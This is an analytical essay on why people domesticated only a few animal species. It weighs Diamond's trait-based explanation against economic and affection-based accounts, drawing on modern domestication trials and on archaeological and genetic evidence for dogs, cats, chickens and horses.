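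Studies of Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of Mongolia, partly test whether horses lacked capture myopathy before domestication. Researchers in Mongolia recorded no deaths from exhaustion or heart trouble due to herding or handling between 1992 and 1999, and in a Hungarian reserve heart conditions accounted for less than one per cent of deaths. But these figures do not include how often people captured the horses, which affects how many die from capture. The horse's ancestors also may not always have been wild, since geneticists place it on the same branch as the horses of Botai in Kazakhstan, which people may have herded more than 5,000 years ago.

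Steklis and colleagues also used the domestication scores to estimate how domesticable extinct ancestors were. They concluded that the common ancestor of horses, asses and zebras had been more domesticable than modern zebras but less so than horses and donkeys. This method estimates an ancestor's score as roughly a weighted average of its descendants' scores, so an intermediate result was almost inevitable and is not independent evidence that zebras became less suitable for domestication.

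### Is a camel easier to domesticate than a sheep?

Steklis and colleagues gave sheep and goats a score of 1, and gave camels, horses and donkeys, which took the directed pathway, a score of 2. They reasoned that this pathway has fewer stages, and so fewer points at which domestication could fail. Their regression therefore measures both whether a species was domesticated and which route it took, and it treats the step from wild animal to sheep as equal to the step from sheep to camel.

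Zeder's view that experienced keepers could work around an animal's awkward traits suggests nearly the opposite ranking. The species domesticated late would be the difficult ones, and their short route to domestication would reflect the keepers' skill.

Steklis and colleagues checked their index against the time since people first interacted closely with each domestic species. The correlation was −0.58, so species with higher scores tended to have a more recent start. But the directed pathway could only begin after people had domesticated other animals, so its species would have a later start even if they were the hardest to domesticate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the index measures how easy a species was to domesticate.

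The researchers replied to Zeder that capture myopathy was associated with lower domestication scores even when they included species from the directed pathway, so an animal's own traits must still have mattered. That conclusion is reasonable, but the argument is circular because they had based the scores on the assumption that directed species were the easiest to domesticate. A yes-or-no score for domestication would avoid the dispute. So would comparing the species that people captured for a purpose and domesticated with those they captured for a purpose but could not breed, although there may be too few well-recorded cases.

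### Usefulness, captive breeding and temper

Steklis and colleagues list 29 traits that writers from Darwin to Zeder proposed, but their regression covers only three of these, plus body mass. They left out the rest because they lacked suitable data or because 65 species were too few to test many traits at once. The omitted traits include usefulness, which Darwin and Galton both considered necessary for domestication, as well as breeding in captivity and low aggression. Milla and colleagues did not measure these three omitted traits either, and no published reply to either study appears to have done so.

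Capture myopathy can serve as a proxy for a tendency to panic, but not for bad temper. An African buffalo that charges its keeper and a gazelle that dies of fright are both hard to keep, but only the gazelle's problem would show up in the regression. Breeding in captivity is easier to check because zoos keep records, but success in a modern zoo with vets and artificial insemination may not show whether Stone Age herders could have bred the species.

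Usefulness is the hardest to add because it is not a fixed trait of the species. One could estimate how much meat, milk or labour each species would have supplied, and compare that with what the best substitute in the same region would have supplied.

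## Did people lack suitable animals, or a reason to keep more of them?

Nobody has estimated how useful each wild species would have been to the people who lived near it, so the argument over usefulness rests on history and on modern attempts to domesticate new animals. Diamond concluded from both that the species themselves were the obstacle. Charles Reed, an American zoologist who pioneered the study of animal bones from archaeological sites, thought that people could have domesticated most social mammals but seldom had a reason to.

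### Diamond's case

Diamond wanted to rule out the idea that people outside Eurasia were less interested in keeping animals, or less good at it. In his 1997 book and a 2002 review he offered six lines of evidence that the animals were the obstacle:

1. People outside Eurasia quickly adopted its livestock once they could get it. The Khoikhoi of southern Africa became herders of sheep and cattle, and Native Americans on the Great Plains took to horses within a few generations.
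2. People everywhere knew their local animals well. They hunted them and reared many kinds as pets, so they had taken the first step towards domestication countless times.
3. People domesticated the most valuable large mammals early. By Diamond's reckoning they had finished by about 2500 BC and added nothing of importance afterwards.
4. People in different regions domesticated some of the same species independently, such as cattle in the Near East and in India.
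5. Modern breeders have had little success with new species, despite their knowledge of genetics. Diamond named the eland, elk, moose, musk ox, zebra and American bison.
6. For many species that people left wild, a biologist can name a trait that stood in the way, such as the grizzly bear's temper.

People domesticated the same few animals early and repeatedly, which is good evidence that those animals were the best candidates. It is weaker evidence that other animals could not be domesticated, since a herder who already had cattle would have had little use for a second-best animal.

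### Reed, Cochran and Caplan

In an essay for the Penn Museum, Reed wrote that the young wild sheep, goats and gazelles he had known were docile from birth and stayed docile if people fed them and treated them well. Diamond thought African buffalo too dangerous to keep, but Reed described a few old bulls in a Ugandan park that moved into the rangers' yards for the cut grass. Boys rode them, and housewives shooed them from the door with brooms. Diamond thought bighorn sheep had the wrong social instincts, but Reed reported that wild bighorns could grow so used to people that a researcher could feed them by hand while fitting radio collars.

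Reed's explanation for the shortage of domestic species was largely economic. Taming and keeping animals wasted energy at first, because people had to support a growing population of animals for several generations before the return improved. Hunting was easier, and people had no need to pen whales or New Zealand's moas when they could kill them. Once a community had sheep, goats, pigs and cattle, these supplied its meat, skins and hair, and Reed asked, "why domesticate gazelles?" He suspected that some peoples had tried other species and given up. Prehistoric rock drawings show giraffes with ropes around their necks, and he suggested that their keepers had found them not worth the labour.

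He also gave a non-economic cause, arguing that as long as the successful hunter was the social ideal, people could not form the cooperative relationship with animals that domestication required.

Most of Reed's examples are of individual animals that lost their fear of people. A few old buffalo bulls that tolerate children are poor evidence of how a herd of cows with calves would behave, or young bulls in the breeding season. His question about gazelles also does not fit the order of events. In the southern Levant, hunters lived largely on gazelles for thousands of years before anyone there had domestic sheep or goats, so sheep cannot be the reason they did not domesticate gazelles first. Diamond's explanation is better for gazelles, and Reed himself conceded that newly tamed ones stay "spooky".

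Gregory Cochran, an American physicist who writes on human evolution, disputed Diamond's evidence from the spread of livestock. He argued that using an animal others have already domesticated is different from domesticating one, so people who took readily to horses might still have left a suitable local species wild. His best example is the African elephant. Local people seem never to have trained it for work, but when the Belgians brought Indian elephant handlers to the Congo, the handlers succeeded. The species was already trainable, and local people had lacked either the technique or a reason to use it. Cochran also pointed out that a new domestic animal has to be better than the existing ones, which is much harder than being good.

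The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2005 post on Econlib, questioned whether the quality of the wild animal mattered so much. People bred maize from a tiny cob to its modern size over thousands of years, and they turned wolves into poodles. A few centuries of breeding might change the zebra just as much. Caplan argued that modern breeders have not done this because it would take generations and would not pay a reasonable rate of return, and because "we've already got something better, anyway". He suspected Diamond of hindsight bias, arguing that if the Incas had conquered Europe with llama cavalry, their historians would now call the horse a hopeless candidate.

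### Can Diamond answer them?

Caplan's point about slow breeding also supports Diamond's argument. As a reader of the Econlib post pointed out, the first people to keep horses could not have waited centuries for a benefit either, so horses must have been useful fairly soon. Another reader suggested that keepers could benefit without any genetic change, because animals in a pen are much easier to kill than animals on the plains. In both cases, an animal had to be tolerable in its wild form before anyone would keep it long enough to improve it. Caplan allowed that Diamond might be right about this.

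Diamond can also accept Cochran's distinction. People who adopted livestock may not have been able to domesticate a wild species, but adopting it shows that neither their diet nor their customs kept them from herding.

Substitutes also cannot explain why people hadn't domesticated more animals before the substitutes arrived. Farmers in Mexico lived in large settlements for thousands of years with dogs and turkeys but no big livestock. Peccaries, piglike animals that Reed was sure people could domesticate, lived nearby. Once the farmers had thinned out the game, they should have had a reason to pen peccaries, but they didn't pen them. Perhaps peccaries are harder to keep in large numbers than Reed believed, or perhaps maize, beans, turkeys and the remaining game were enough. The case is hard to explain by usefulness alone.

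Diamond's use of modern failures to domesticate animals is less secure. One of Caplan's readers noticed that Diamond argues Eurasian farmers had no reason to domesticate another wild barley when they already had a domestic one, but does not make the same allowance for European colonists, who already had horses when they gave up on the zebra.

### When is a species worth keeping?

Diamond and his critics disagree about the size of the terms in one inequality. People have a material reason to keep a species if

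*R* − *C* > *H* and *R* − *C* > *S*

where *R* and *C* are, as before, the material return and the keeping cost. *H* is what the keeper would gain, after costs, by hunting the species instead, and *S* is what the same food, space and labour would yield if spent on an animal the keeper already has. Because *H* and *S* cover the alternative uses of those resources, *C* leaves them out here.

Suppose a household can spend a year's labour on hunting gazelles, keeping gazelles or keeping sheep. All the numbers in this example are invented.

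| Situation | Hunting gazelles | Keeping gazelles | Keeping sheep | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of game, sheep still like their wild ancestors | 6 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 11 − 7 = 4 | Hunt |
| Scarce game, sheep still like their wild ancestors | 2 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 11 − 7 = 4 | Keep sheep |
| Scarce game, sheep after centuries of breeding | 2 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 15 − 5 = 10 | Keep sheep |

In the second situation, a household without sheep would keep gazelles, because 3 is more than 2. Sheep start out only one unit ahead of gazelles, and breeding then widens the lead to seven. Two wild species that start out nearly equal can therefore end up looking as if only one was ever suited to farming.

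Reed and Caplan see it that way. Diamond would put *C* much higher for gazelles. If so many die in the pen that *C* is 12, the household loses 2 units a year by keeping them, and it would leave them wild even if it had no sheep and no game to hunt.

The example also shows why breeders rarely try to close such a gap. If 60 years of breeding raised gazelles' net return from 3 to 12 units a year, with all the improvement coming at the end, the breeder would give up 7 units a year during that time to gain 2 a year afterwards. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the loss is worth about 133 units today and the gain about 2. Even at 1 per cent, the loss is worth about 315 units and the gain about 110.

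### What happened when people tried?

Modern attempts to domesticate animals show which term of the inequality mattered in each case. But they are an unfair test, because nearly everyone who made them could also buy a cow, a sheep or a mule.

| Animal | Attempt | Outcome | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Coach teams in the Transvaal by 1893; US breeding programme from 1904 | Abandoned | Substitutes, then temper |
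| Moose | Soviet farms from the 1940s | One small herd for milk and visitors | Biology |
| Musk ox | Farms in North America and Norway from 1954 | A few small herds | Cost |
| Eland | Ukraine from the 1890s; ranches in southern Africa | Small herds | Substitutes |
| Bison | North American ranches from the 1870s | Several hundred thousand animals | Substitutes, outside a small market |
| Red deer | New Zealand farms from about 1970 | More than 1.5 million at the peak | High return, costly hunting |
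| Fox and mink | Fur farms from the late nineteenth century | Tens of millions of pelts a year at the peak | High return |
| Atlantic salmon | Norwegian sea cages from about 1970 | More than two million tonnes a year worldwide | High return, limited wild catch |

**Zebras.** The Spectator (1901) described two trials in southern Africa with contrasting results. The firm that ran coaches north from Pretoria bought eight half-grown zebras to help during the season of horse sickness, a disease that killed many horses. The zebras took a month to train and ran in harness with six mules. According to the article, they pulled willingly and never kicked, and their only fault was that they tended to bite when first handled. In the other trial, hunters brought in sixteen zebras that seemed perfectly tame but could not stand regular coach work and were more trouble than horses and mules. The writer thought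 that where horses and mules could not live, zebras would still be less trouble than human porters.

The American programme began with a single Grevy's zebra stallion, Dan, whom the ruler of Abyssinia gave to Theodore Roosevelt in 1904. The archaeologist William Taylor tells the story in Smithsonian magazine's *How Dan the Zebra Stopped an Ill-Fated Government Breeding Program*. Dan attacked his keepers and tried to kill a mare put in his paddock. He mated with donkeys, and zebra-donkey crosses were calmer, but they showed little inclination to work. They were also infertile, so the breeders had to start again with every generation, and eventually the money ran out.

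These trials tested taming and crossbreeding. None of the breeders tried Caplan's idea of mating the calmest zebras with each other for many generations. The trials therefore show that a zebra straight from the wild compared badly with a mule. Motor vehicles soon removed the reason to try to breed a better zebra.

Soviet planners had a good economic case for domesticating moose. Loggers were burning thousands of tons of branches and bark because these cost too much to move, and moose could eat them on site and turn them into meat. But moose-farm.ru's *The Conquest of the Nature*, by a researcher who worked with the animals, reports that keepers at the first farm, on the Pechora river in northern Russia, had to bottle-feed every calf, and the labour made the meat unprofitable. It also says that the moose were such weak draught animals that a driver had to help one pull a lightly loaded sledge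 uphill.

A second farm opened near Kostroma in 1963 with plans for 800 moose, but in the 1970s it had no more than 20. Calves stayed together, but adults dispersed to their own home ranges despite fences, whips and shackles. The milking cows fed almost entirely within 3,000 hectares but wandered over 36,000, far more than the farm could fence. Close confinement didn't work either, since the moose died young in most zoos that tried it. Cows in the surviving herd now range freely and come back to be milked. According to moose-farm.ru's *Moose Milk*, they give about 2.5 litres of milk a day on average, which the farm sells for medical use. *Improvement of the elk domestication technology at Sumarokovsky State Nature Reserve* (2020) calls Kostroma the world's largest centre for domesticating moose and describes the growing role of tourism there.

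Even this herd is only partly domestic. *The Study of Moose Behavior on the Kostroma Moose Farm* covered 35 adult farm cows and about 50 wild bulls in the breeding season between 1977 and 1990, so wild bulls probably fathered many of the calves. The moose is the clearest case here of biology deciding the result, because its solitary habits and its diet ruled out the cheap herding that meat farming depends on. The *Conquest* page reports that the people of Yakutia, in Siberia, had already switched from breeding moose to breeding reindeer between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries.

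The musk ox lives in herds and grows an underwool called qiviut, which is about eight times as warm as sheep's wool. John Teal, an American anthropologist, caught his first calves in Canada in 1954 and took them to his farm in Vermont. *The history of the musk ox farm in Bardu, Arctic Norway* (Wilkinson, 2025) reports that the aim was to find an animal that needed no winter barn. The musk oxen didn't need one, but several died of heat, and they needed an air-conditioned barn in summer.

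Wilkinson, who worked for Teal, counts only six large musk ox farms in history. The one at Bardu began with 25 calves from Greenland in 1969. Its staff did not tame the animals and could not contain the bulls in the breeding season, and in 1975 an escaped bull killed a local hunter. The farm closed soon afterwards. Wilkinson also blames a chronic lack of money and the lack of a clear plan. A farm in northern Quebec began releasing its animals in 1973, and they have thrived in the wild.

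Alaska had more success, because Teal's project there supplied qiviut to a cooperative of mostly Inuit women, who knitted it into luxury clothing. By 2008 they had made about 97,000 garments and earned roughly $6 million in 2022 prices. Over four decades, with some 165 active knitters, that averaged less than $1,000 each a year. This was useful extra income, but small for an industry that depended on keeping large and sometimes dangerous animals. The main herd now belongs to a non-profit at Palmer, near Anchorage. Radio Canada International's *Qiviut* put it at 73 animals, and the National Park Service's *The Incredible Journey* at about a hundred.

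Musk oxen compare poorly with sheep, which explains much of this. Helfferich (2008), in *The Muskox*, reports that an adult musk ox yields five to eight pounds of underwool, called qiviut, each year. A much smaller Merino sheep produces about as much wool at one shearing. A shearer can take off a sheep's whole fleece, but a musk ox keeper has to comb out the qiviut and separate it from coarse hair. Many calves also die. Helfferich adds that shipping food to Alaska had long been cheaper than farming there, which weakened the case for raising musk oxen for meat. None of this rules out domesticating musk oxen, but keeping them has seldom paid without donors, and people have bred them for only a few decades, compared with ten thousand years for sheep.

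Eland and bison both breed well under human care, but cattle limited the demand for them. Askania-Nova, an estate in southern Ukraine that became a nature reserve, has bred eland since the 1890s, and its workers have milked them. African ranchers have kept eland for meat because they cope well with dry country, but they need higher fences than cattle do. Bison ranching grew only after hunters had destroyed the wild herds. Reed would expect this, since nobody needed to own a bison while tens of millions lived on the plains. Ranchers now sell the meat at a premium as a lean alternative to beef. That market can support hundreds of thousands of bison, but cattle remain far more numerous.

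New Zealand's red deer illustrate the hunting term, *H*, well. Settlers introduced the deer for sport, and they multiplied until the government paid people to shoot them. In the 1960s hunters began shooting them from helicopters and exporting the venison. Wild deer became scarce, so hunting became more expensive just as a market for the meat had developed. After the government legalised deer farming in 1969, the helicopter crews switched to catching live animals to stock the farms. Farmers also sold the growing antlers to Asian buyers for traditional medicine. Tall fences dealt with the deer's nervousness, and removing antlers eased the problem of stags fighting. The national herd has since fallen by about half, partly because farmers found that dairy cows paid better on the same land.

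Foxes, mink and fish fail Diamond's diet test for carnivores, and foxes and mink are not herd animals either. Fur farmers kept foxes and mink anyway because a pelt was worth far more than the same weight of meat, and because they could feed the animals cheaply on waste from slaughterhouses and fish factories. Foxes also give Caplan some support. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and after ten generations roughly a fifth of the cubs were eager for human contact. But he started with foxes from fur farms that had been breeding them for decades, not with wild animals. Zebras also take several years to mature, while foxes take less than one, so ten generations of zebras would take longer than most breeders' careers.

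Salmon eat other fish, but they use little energy to keep warm and put on weight more efficiently than cattle. Norwegian breeders began selecting them in the 1970s and about doubled their growth rate within a few decades. Fishing was a poor alternative because rivers could not supply many more wild salmon, and no other farmed animal tasted the same. Farmers could meet the demand for salmon because they had floating cages, factory-made feed and, later, vaccines. Stone Age fishermen had access to the same fish but none of this technology, so keeping salmon would have been prohibitively difficult for them.

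## Were animals first kept because they were useful?

New Zealand's deer farmers and Norway's salmon farmers knew what they wanted from their animals before they started farming them. The first people to keep sheep or wolves had no such model to follow and may have had quite different reasons. In 1863, Galton called a store of future food "undoubtedly the most durable reason" for keeping a herd, but thought that a chief's pleasure in owning animals probably came earlier. In his account, whatever a chief liked became almost sacred, and his people learned to herd well because they feared what would happen if they lost one of his animals.

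Galton based this partly on his observations in what is now Namibia. The cattle-keepers he called the Damara, who call themselves the Herero, prized their oxen far more for their looks than for their beef. They killed oxen only on important occasions and would hardly sell him any. But the Herero came from a long line of herders, so their attitudes are weak evidence about the first people to keep cattle. Their herds were also more useful than he implied, because they lived largely on milk, which they could take without killing or selling an animal.

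Galton thought most domestication began with pets. Travellers told him that women in the Amazon tamed monkeys and even suckled them. An explorer of northern Canada had described two young moose that followed their owner's canoe along the riverbank and nuzzled people whenever they landed. Galton reckoned that people made such "half unconscious attempts at domestication" in thousands of places every year. Nearly all of them failed, and he used a story from the Shetland Islands, north of Scotland, to explain why.

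A fisherman there caught a young seal, which became very affectionate. It stayed around his hut and caught its own fish. As it grew, it became wilful and heavy, pushed the children about and snapped at strangers. The household found it a nuisance but could not bear to kill it, so the fisherman took it far out in his boat and dropped it into a stormy sea. Within a day or two it was back at the hut. A visiting sportsman later shot it as it basked, not knowing it was tame. Galton argued that if the seal had been useful and no trouble, the fisherman would have caught others and guarded them, and might have ended up with a domestic breed.

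On this account, people take in young animals because they are appealing but keep the adults only if they are useful. The seal is a poor test of this because it was troublesome as well as useless. It took none of its owner's food, so the problem was the danger to his children. He might have kept a gentler seal for years even if it did no work.

### Hunters who became herders

Sheep, goats and cattle provide the best evidence that people first kept animals for a material return. Archaeologists can often tell an animal's age at death, and sometimes its sex, from its teeth and bones. A hunter who wants the most meat from each kill takes large adults. A herder keeps the females for breeding and slaughters most of the males when they are nearly full-grown, because feeding them longer adds little meat. Larson and Fuller report that hunters in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern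 Mediterranean to western Iran, began to change how they managed sheep, goats, pigs and cattle about 11,700 years ago. By 10,000 years ago, people were killing mainly young males and letting the females live.

People seem to have begun keeping prey animals because game was scarce. Bones from Sha'ar Hagolan in Israel indicate that people had severely overhunted wild cattle and boar before domesticating them. Larson and Fuller infer that this shortage started people on the prey pathway, so they did not need to have domestic animals in mind. In the earlier inequality, *H*, the net gain from hunting, had fallen until keeping the animals was the better choice.

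Cyprus offers clearer evidence of intent. Russell (2022), in *Wild Meets Domestic in the Near Eastern Neolithic*, describes how people stocked the island, which had almost no native land mammals. Early visitors seem to have released wild boar to hunt on later trips. From about 8500 BC, settlers also shipped over cattle, sheep, goats, fallow deer and foxes, all still wild in form. Establishing a species took more than one breeding pair, so the settlers must have thought the animals worth a great deal of effort. They herded the cattle, sheep and goats but let the deer and foxes loose and hunted them. The deer supplied meat too, yet they never became domestic. Russell suggests that deer hunting may have been a way to prove manhood, and that people may have wanted foxes for ceremonial costumes or as companions.

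Kill patterns can be evidence that people managed animals for meat, but they don't show why anyone caught the first lamb. A village that began with orphaned lambs as pets, or with a small flock for feasts, would still have had surplus males to slaughter. Sparing females doesn't prove herding either, since Near Eastern hunters did the same with gazelles.

### Animals that moved in

Cats could begin living with people before anyone wanted them. Mice colonised the grain stores of early farming villages, and wildcats came for the mice. According to Larson and Fuller, people had taken cats to Cyprus by about 11,000 years ago. At Shillourokambos, a village on the island, people buried a cat close to a human grave about 9,500 years ago. Someone there probably valued that cat for more than its hunting, but the villagers in general could put up with cats simply because they protected the grain and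 needed almost nothing from people. Usefulness can therefore favour a species without being anyone's motive for taking it in.

Even an animal that is useful and takes almost no effort to keep may not become domestic. In 2014 Larson and Fuller counted cats from early Chinese villages as another example of this process. Researchers have since identified the bones as leopard cats, a different species from the house cat. Ancient DNA published in 2025 indicates that leopard cats lived around Chinese settlements for about 3,500 years without founding a domestic population, and that house cats arrived from the west much later. Other DNA results from the same year suggest that domestic cats reached Europe from North Africa only about 2,000 years ago, so the early cats of Cyprus may not be the ancestors of today's pets.

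Chickens may have started living alongside people in the same way as cats. Peters, Lebrasseur and colleagues (2022), in *The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens*, reviewed finds from about 600 sites in 89 countries. Early chickens tended to appear with the first rice and millet farming, so Peters and colleagues suggest that stored grain drew in the wild junglefowl. The earliest undisputed chickens, according to *Ancient DNA unravels the history of chickens in the Baltic Sea region* (2026), come from Ban Non Wat in Thailand and date to 1650–1250 BC. The place of origin is still disputed, and *Archaeological and molecular evidence for ancient chickens in Central Asia* (2024) lists candidates from India to northern China.

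### Wolves as scavengers or as pets

Dogs are harder to explain, because hunter-gatherers domesticated them before anyone farmed or stored grain. According to *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (2023), the earliest widely accepted dog remains come from Spain, Germany and Switzerland and are 17,000 to 14,000 years old. Some researchers think domestication began as early as 40,000 years ago.

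In the most popular account, wolves took the commensal pathway by scavenging around human camps, and people later found that they made good guards and hunting partners. Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption*, rejects this account. In the coldest part of the last ice age, Europe may have had fewer than 30,000 people, who lived in small groups and moved often. A wolf needs six or seven pounds of protein-rich food a day to breed successfully, so a pack of six would have needed about 40 pounds a day from the leftovers of perhaps 25 people. Recent hunter-gatherers are also careful not to leave animal remains lying around. Wolves that had lost their fear of people would also have been dangerous. French archives record more than 3,000 fatal wolf attacks between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries, mostly by healthy animals.

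Larson and Fuller had proposed a version that avoids some of these problems. Some North American wolves follow migrating caribou and have become genetically distinct from wolves that stay in the forest. An ice-age population could have followed human hunters in the same way. These wolves would not have depended on one permanent rubbish heap, but they would still have needed enough food.

Serpell thinks instead that people took wolf pups from their dens and raised them as pets. Pups form social bonds mainly between one and three weeks of age, so people would have had to take them before they were weaned. Women may have suckled them, as women in some recent hunter-gatherer societies did. A wolf raised this way would have been much safer around children than one that had merely got used to people. Serpell also points out that nearly all the work dogs do, such as hunting and herding, depends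 on a bond with people, so the bond probably came before the work.

People may not have first wanted wolves as hunting aids. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (2025) notes that early hunters killed their prey by direct impact, so they had less need of an animal to track or retrieve it.

A burial at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany is good evidence of affection for a dog. About 14,000 years ago, people buried a young dog there with two humans. Damage to its teeth suggests that it had been seriously ill, probably with distemper, for at least six weeks before it died. It could hardly have lived that long without nursing, and it would have been too sick to work. But it was already a dog, so the burial doesn't show why people took in the first wolves.

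The main objection to the pet account is that many societies keep wild pets, while domestication has been rare. Aboriginal Australians regularly caught and cherished dingo pups, but they fed them poorly, and most returned to the wild as adults. Serpell attributes this to people always being able to get new pups, while adults ate a lot and stole food. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* uses these relationships to support the pet account. They are good evidence that hunter-gatherers adopt wild pups, but much weaker evidence that adoption leads to domestication.

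Serpell suggests that wolves turned out differently because their keepers had meat to spare. People can get only about a fifth of their energy from protein, so ice-age hunters may have had more lean meat in winter than they could use. They could have fed it to wolves with almost no loss to themselves. If this is right, wolves could have stayed and bred beside people for generations even if people gained little from keeping them.

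Brumm (2022), in *Pigs as Pets*, makes a similar proposal about the Sulawesi warty pig, a small wild pig from Indonesia. People on Sulawesi painted these pigs at least 45,500 years ago and hunted them for tens of thousands of years. Brumm suggests that foragers raided nests for piglets, which women suckled. They would have eaten some of the piglets and kept others they had grown fond of. Once weaned, a pig could live largely on roots and scraps. Brumm cites a survey of 60 societies that found pet pigs in about one in ten, but acknowledges there is no clear evidence that anyone domesticated the warty pig before farming. The proposal also involves mixed motives, since the same litter could supply both meat and pets.

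### Feasts, prestige and ritual

In a modern counterpart to Galton's idea about chiefs, the archaeologist Brian Hayden has argued that ambitious people first raised animals to serve at feasts, which won them status and followers. Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in central Turkey occupied from 7100 to 6000 BC, does not fit this idea well. According to Russell, domestic sheep and goats supplied most of the everyday meat there, while the earlier feasts featured mainly wild cattle and wild members of the horse family. People set the horns of wild bulls, but hardly ever those of domestic animals, into benches and walls.

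The people of Çatalhöyük could have kept domestic cattle, as herders further east already did, but went without them for centuries. The prestige of hunting wild bulls may even have been a reason not to tame them. But herding was already more than a thousand years old when people founded the settlement, so the site is only indirect evidence about the first herders.

Chickens in Europe are a stronger case of animals that people valued before they ate them. Best, Doherty and colleagues radiocarbon-dated 23 bones from supposedly early sites in Europe, Turkey and Morocco (*Redefining the timing and circumstances of the chicken's introduction to Europe*, 2022). Eighteen were younger than archaeologists had thought, and the team found no evidence of chickens in Europe before the first millennium BC.

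Many of the earliest chickens found in northern Europe are whole skeletons that people buried without butchering. In southern England, a cockerel from Houghton Down was probably over two years old, and a hen from Weston Down had a healed leg fracture, possibly because someone looked after her. Chickens became common food in Britain only centuries later, under the Romans. Julius Caesar wrote that the Britons kept hares, chickens and geese for amusement and thought it wrong to eat them.

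These birds can't show why people domesticated the chicken, because it was already domestic when it reached Europe. The sample may also miss early chickens that people cooked, because archaeologists often excavate graves and prefer to date whole skeletons. The birds could also have been of some use alive, for their eggs or for crowing at dawn. Even so, the burials suggest that people can maintain a domestic population for centuries with little material return.

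### Riding, meat and the horse

Horses fit the economic explanation much better. Larson and Fuller wrote in 2014 that herders on the grasslands of Central Asia might have ridden tame horses to hunt wild ones as early as 7,000 years ago. The evidence was tooth wear that could have come from a bit, although other researchers doubt that bits caused it. Physical changes due to more intensive breeding came later, between 5,500 and 4,000 years ago.

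In 2024, geneticists who had analysed 475 ancient horse genomes dated the breeding of modern horses to about 2200 BC, near the end of that period. Close relatives were mating more often by then, and the time between generations had become much shorter, which suggests that people were choosing the pairs and breeding them young. These horses soon replaced nearly all others in Eurasia, probably because people wanted them for riding and pulling chariots.

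The geneticists also found shortened generation times in horses from around 3500 BC at Botai in Kazakhstan, where people relied mainly on horses for food. These horses belonged to a different lineage from the modern horse. People may therefore have bred horses for food more than a thousand years before they bred the modern horse for transport.

### Uses that came later

Several uses that now seem to explain why people keep livestock developed long after domestication. Archaeologists call this change the secondary products revolution, because people began to use living animals for products and work, such as wool, milk and pulling power, as well as relying on their meat. Wild sheep have hairy coats with only a short woolly layer underneath, so the first herders had no fleece to shear. Larson and Fuller link specialised wool production to the growth of cities in Mesopotamia, thousands of years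 after the first flocks. Cattle became useful for ploughing only after people invented the plough. Wild hens lay few eggs because eggs take a lot of energy to produce, and laying many depends on the extra food that people provide.

Milk is a less clear case. Residues in pottery show that people in Neolithic Turkey and Europe consumed it, but herds managed mainly for milk appeared millennia later. People could have benefited from small amounts early on. Galton had seen small children in southern Africa drink straight from his goats, and the goats seemed to seek the children out. But a wild goat produces little more milk than her kid needs, so milk probably added little to the benefits of keeping animals at first.

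These later uses help explain why people went on keeping livestock and took it to new regions. They cannot have motivated the first keepers, who had no way to foresee them. Adding up what a cow or sheep provides today therefore greatly overstates what anyone could have expected from its wild ancestor.

### Starting to keep a species and establishing a population

People sometimes begin to keep a species without expecting a material return. In many societies they raise young wild animals simply because they like them, and cats probably moved into human settlements on their own. Expected usefulness is a good explanation for horses, donkeys and camels, which people captured for a purpose. It also fits sheep, goats and cattle fairly well, since people were trying to secure their meat supply, even if they didn't foresee domestic herds. Of the early domestic animals, the wolf is the one people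 most plausibly first kept out of affection, but the evidence is too thin to be sure.

The evidence better supports the claim that captives form a lasting domestic population only if they are useful. In most of the ancient cases that archaeologists can reconstruct, the animals provided meat, transport or pest control while they were becoming domestic. In Australia, affection alone did not turn dingo pups into a domestic breed.

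This support is weaker than it seems, partly because signs of butchery are easier to recognise in bones than signs of companionship. The dingoes' lack of usefulness was also not the only reason they didn't stay. They ate a lot and stole food, and nobody stopped the adults from leaving to breed in the wild. If people had been able to feed adult dingoes easily and keep them in camp, affection might have been enough. Serpell's theory implies that something like this happened with wolves. Testing it would require evidence that the earliest dogs lived with people who had meat to spare and no work for the dogs to do, and nobody has yet found a site that clearly shows both.

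## Do keepers maintain species that give them nothing material?

People today keep many animals that supply no food, fibre or work. These animals are a test of the claim that keepers maintain a population only as long as it is useful to them. Some ants and fish also keep other species, which raises the question of whether only people keep animals without material benefit.

### Pets and sacred animals

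In *Heterospecific social behavior in primates*, Grueter, Roncin and colleagues (2026) use "pet" to mean an animal kept for pleasure rather than utility, although they allow that one animal can provide both. They also cite a broader definition of "companion animal" that includes guide dogs and police dogs. Those dogs do useful work, so only the narrower definition is useful for testing the economic explanation.

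In 2024 the American Veterinary Medical Association estimated that American households had about 90 million dogs and 74 million cats. The American Pet Products Association, a trade body, put spending on pets that year at about $152 billion, more than half of what American farmers earned from livestock, milk and eggs. Some of these dogs guard houses and some of the cats catch mice. But owners often pay a vet far more than a replacement would cost, which makes little sense if they only want a service that any dog or cat could provide.

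Most pets belong to species that people first found useful, so they are not evidence that a domestic population can begin without a material return. Even the hamster is a poor example, because zoologists caught a litter in 1930 for medical research and its descendants became pets later. The budgerigar is a much better example. The naturalist John Gould brought live birds from Australia to Britain in 1840, and European breeders soon had a stock that no longer depended on imports. They have since bred larger birds in dozens of colours. Nobody keeps budgerigars for meat or work, and breeders can sell them only because buyers enjoy their company. The strict claim that captives form a lasting domestic population only if they give a material return is therefore false.

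Religion has had a similar effect. Goldfish descend from a carp that people in China ate. Buddhists there gained merit by releasing captive animals, and they put the rare gold-coloured fish into temple ponds, where nobody would eat them. Later owners bred them for their looks.

India's cows are a weaker example of animals kept for no material return. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in the 1960s that the Hindu ban on killing them made economic sense. Cows gave milk, dung for fuel and the oxen that pulled ploughs, so a farmer who ate his cow during a drought could not plough when the rain came. His argument does not explain the charitable shelters that feed cows too old to give milk. But many owners turn unproductive cows loose rather than pay for their care. India's 2019 livestock census counted about five million stray cattle.

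The rats at the Karni Mata temple in Rajasthan are harder to explain by usefulness, because worshippers bring milk and grain to some 20,000 of them and get nothing material back. But reverence does not always lead people to breed an animal. Ancient Egyptians mummified millions of ibises as offerings, yet a 2019 study of DNA from some of the mummies suggests that priests caught or fed wild birds rather than keeping a separate captive stock.

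### Species that survive only in captivity

Zoos grew out of the menageries that rulers kept for prestige and amusement. *Mammalian Collection on Noah's Ark* reports that 872 zoos and aquariums held more than seven million animals in early 2011. A popular animal earns its zoo money only because visitors like looking at it.

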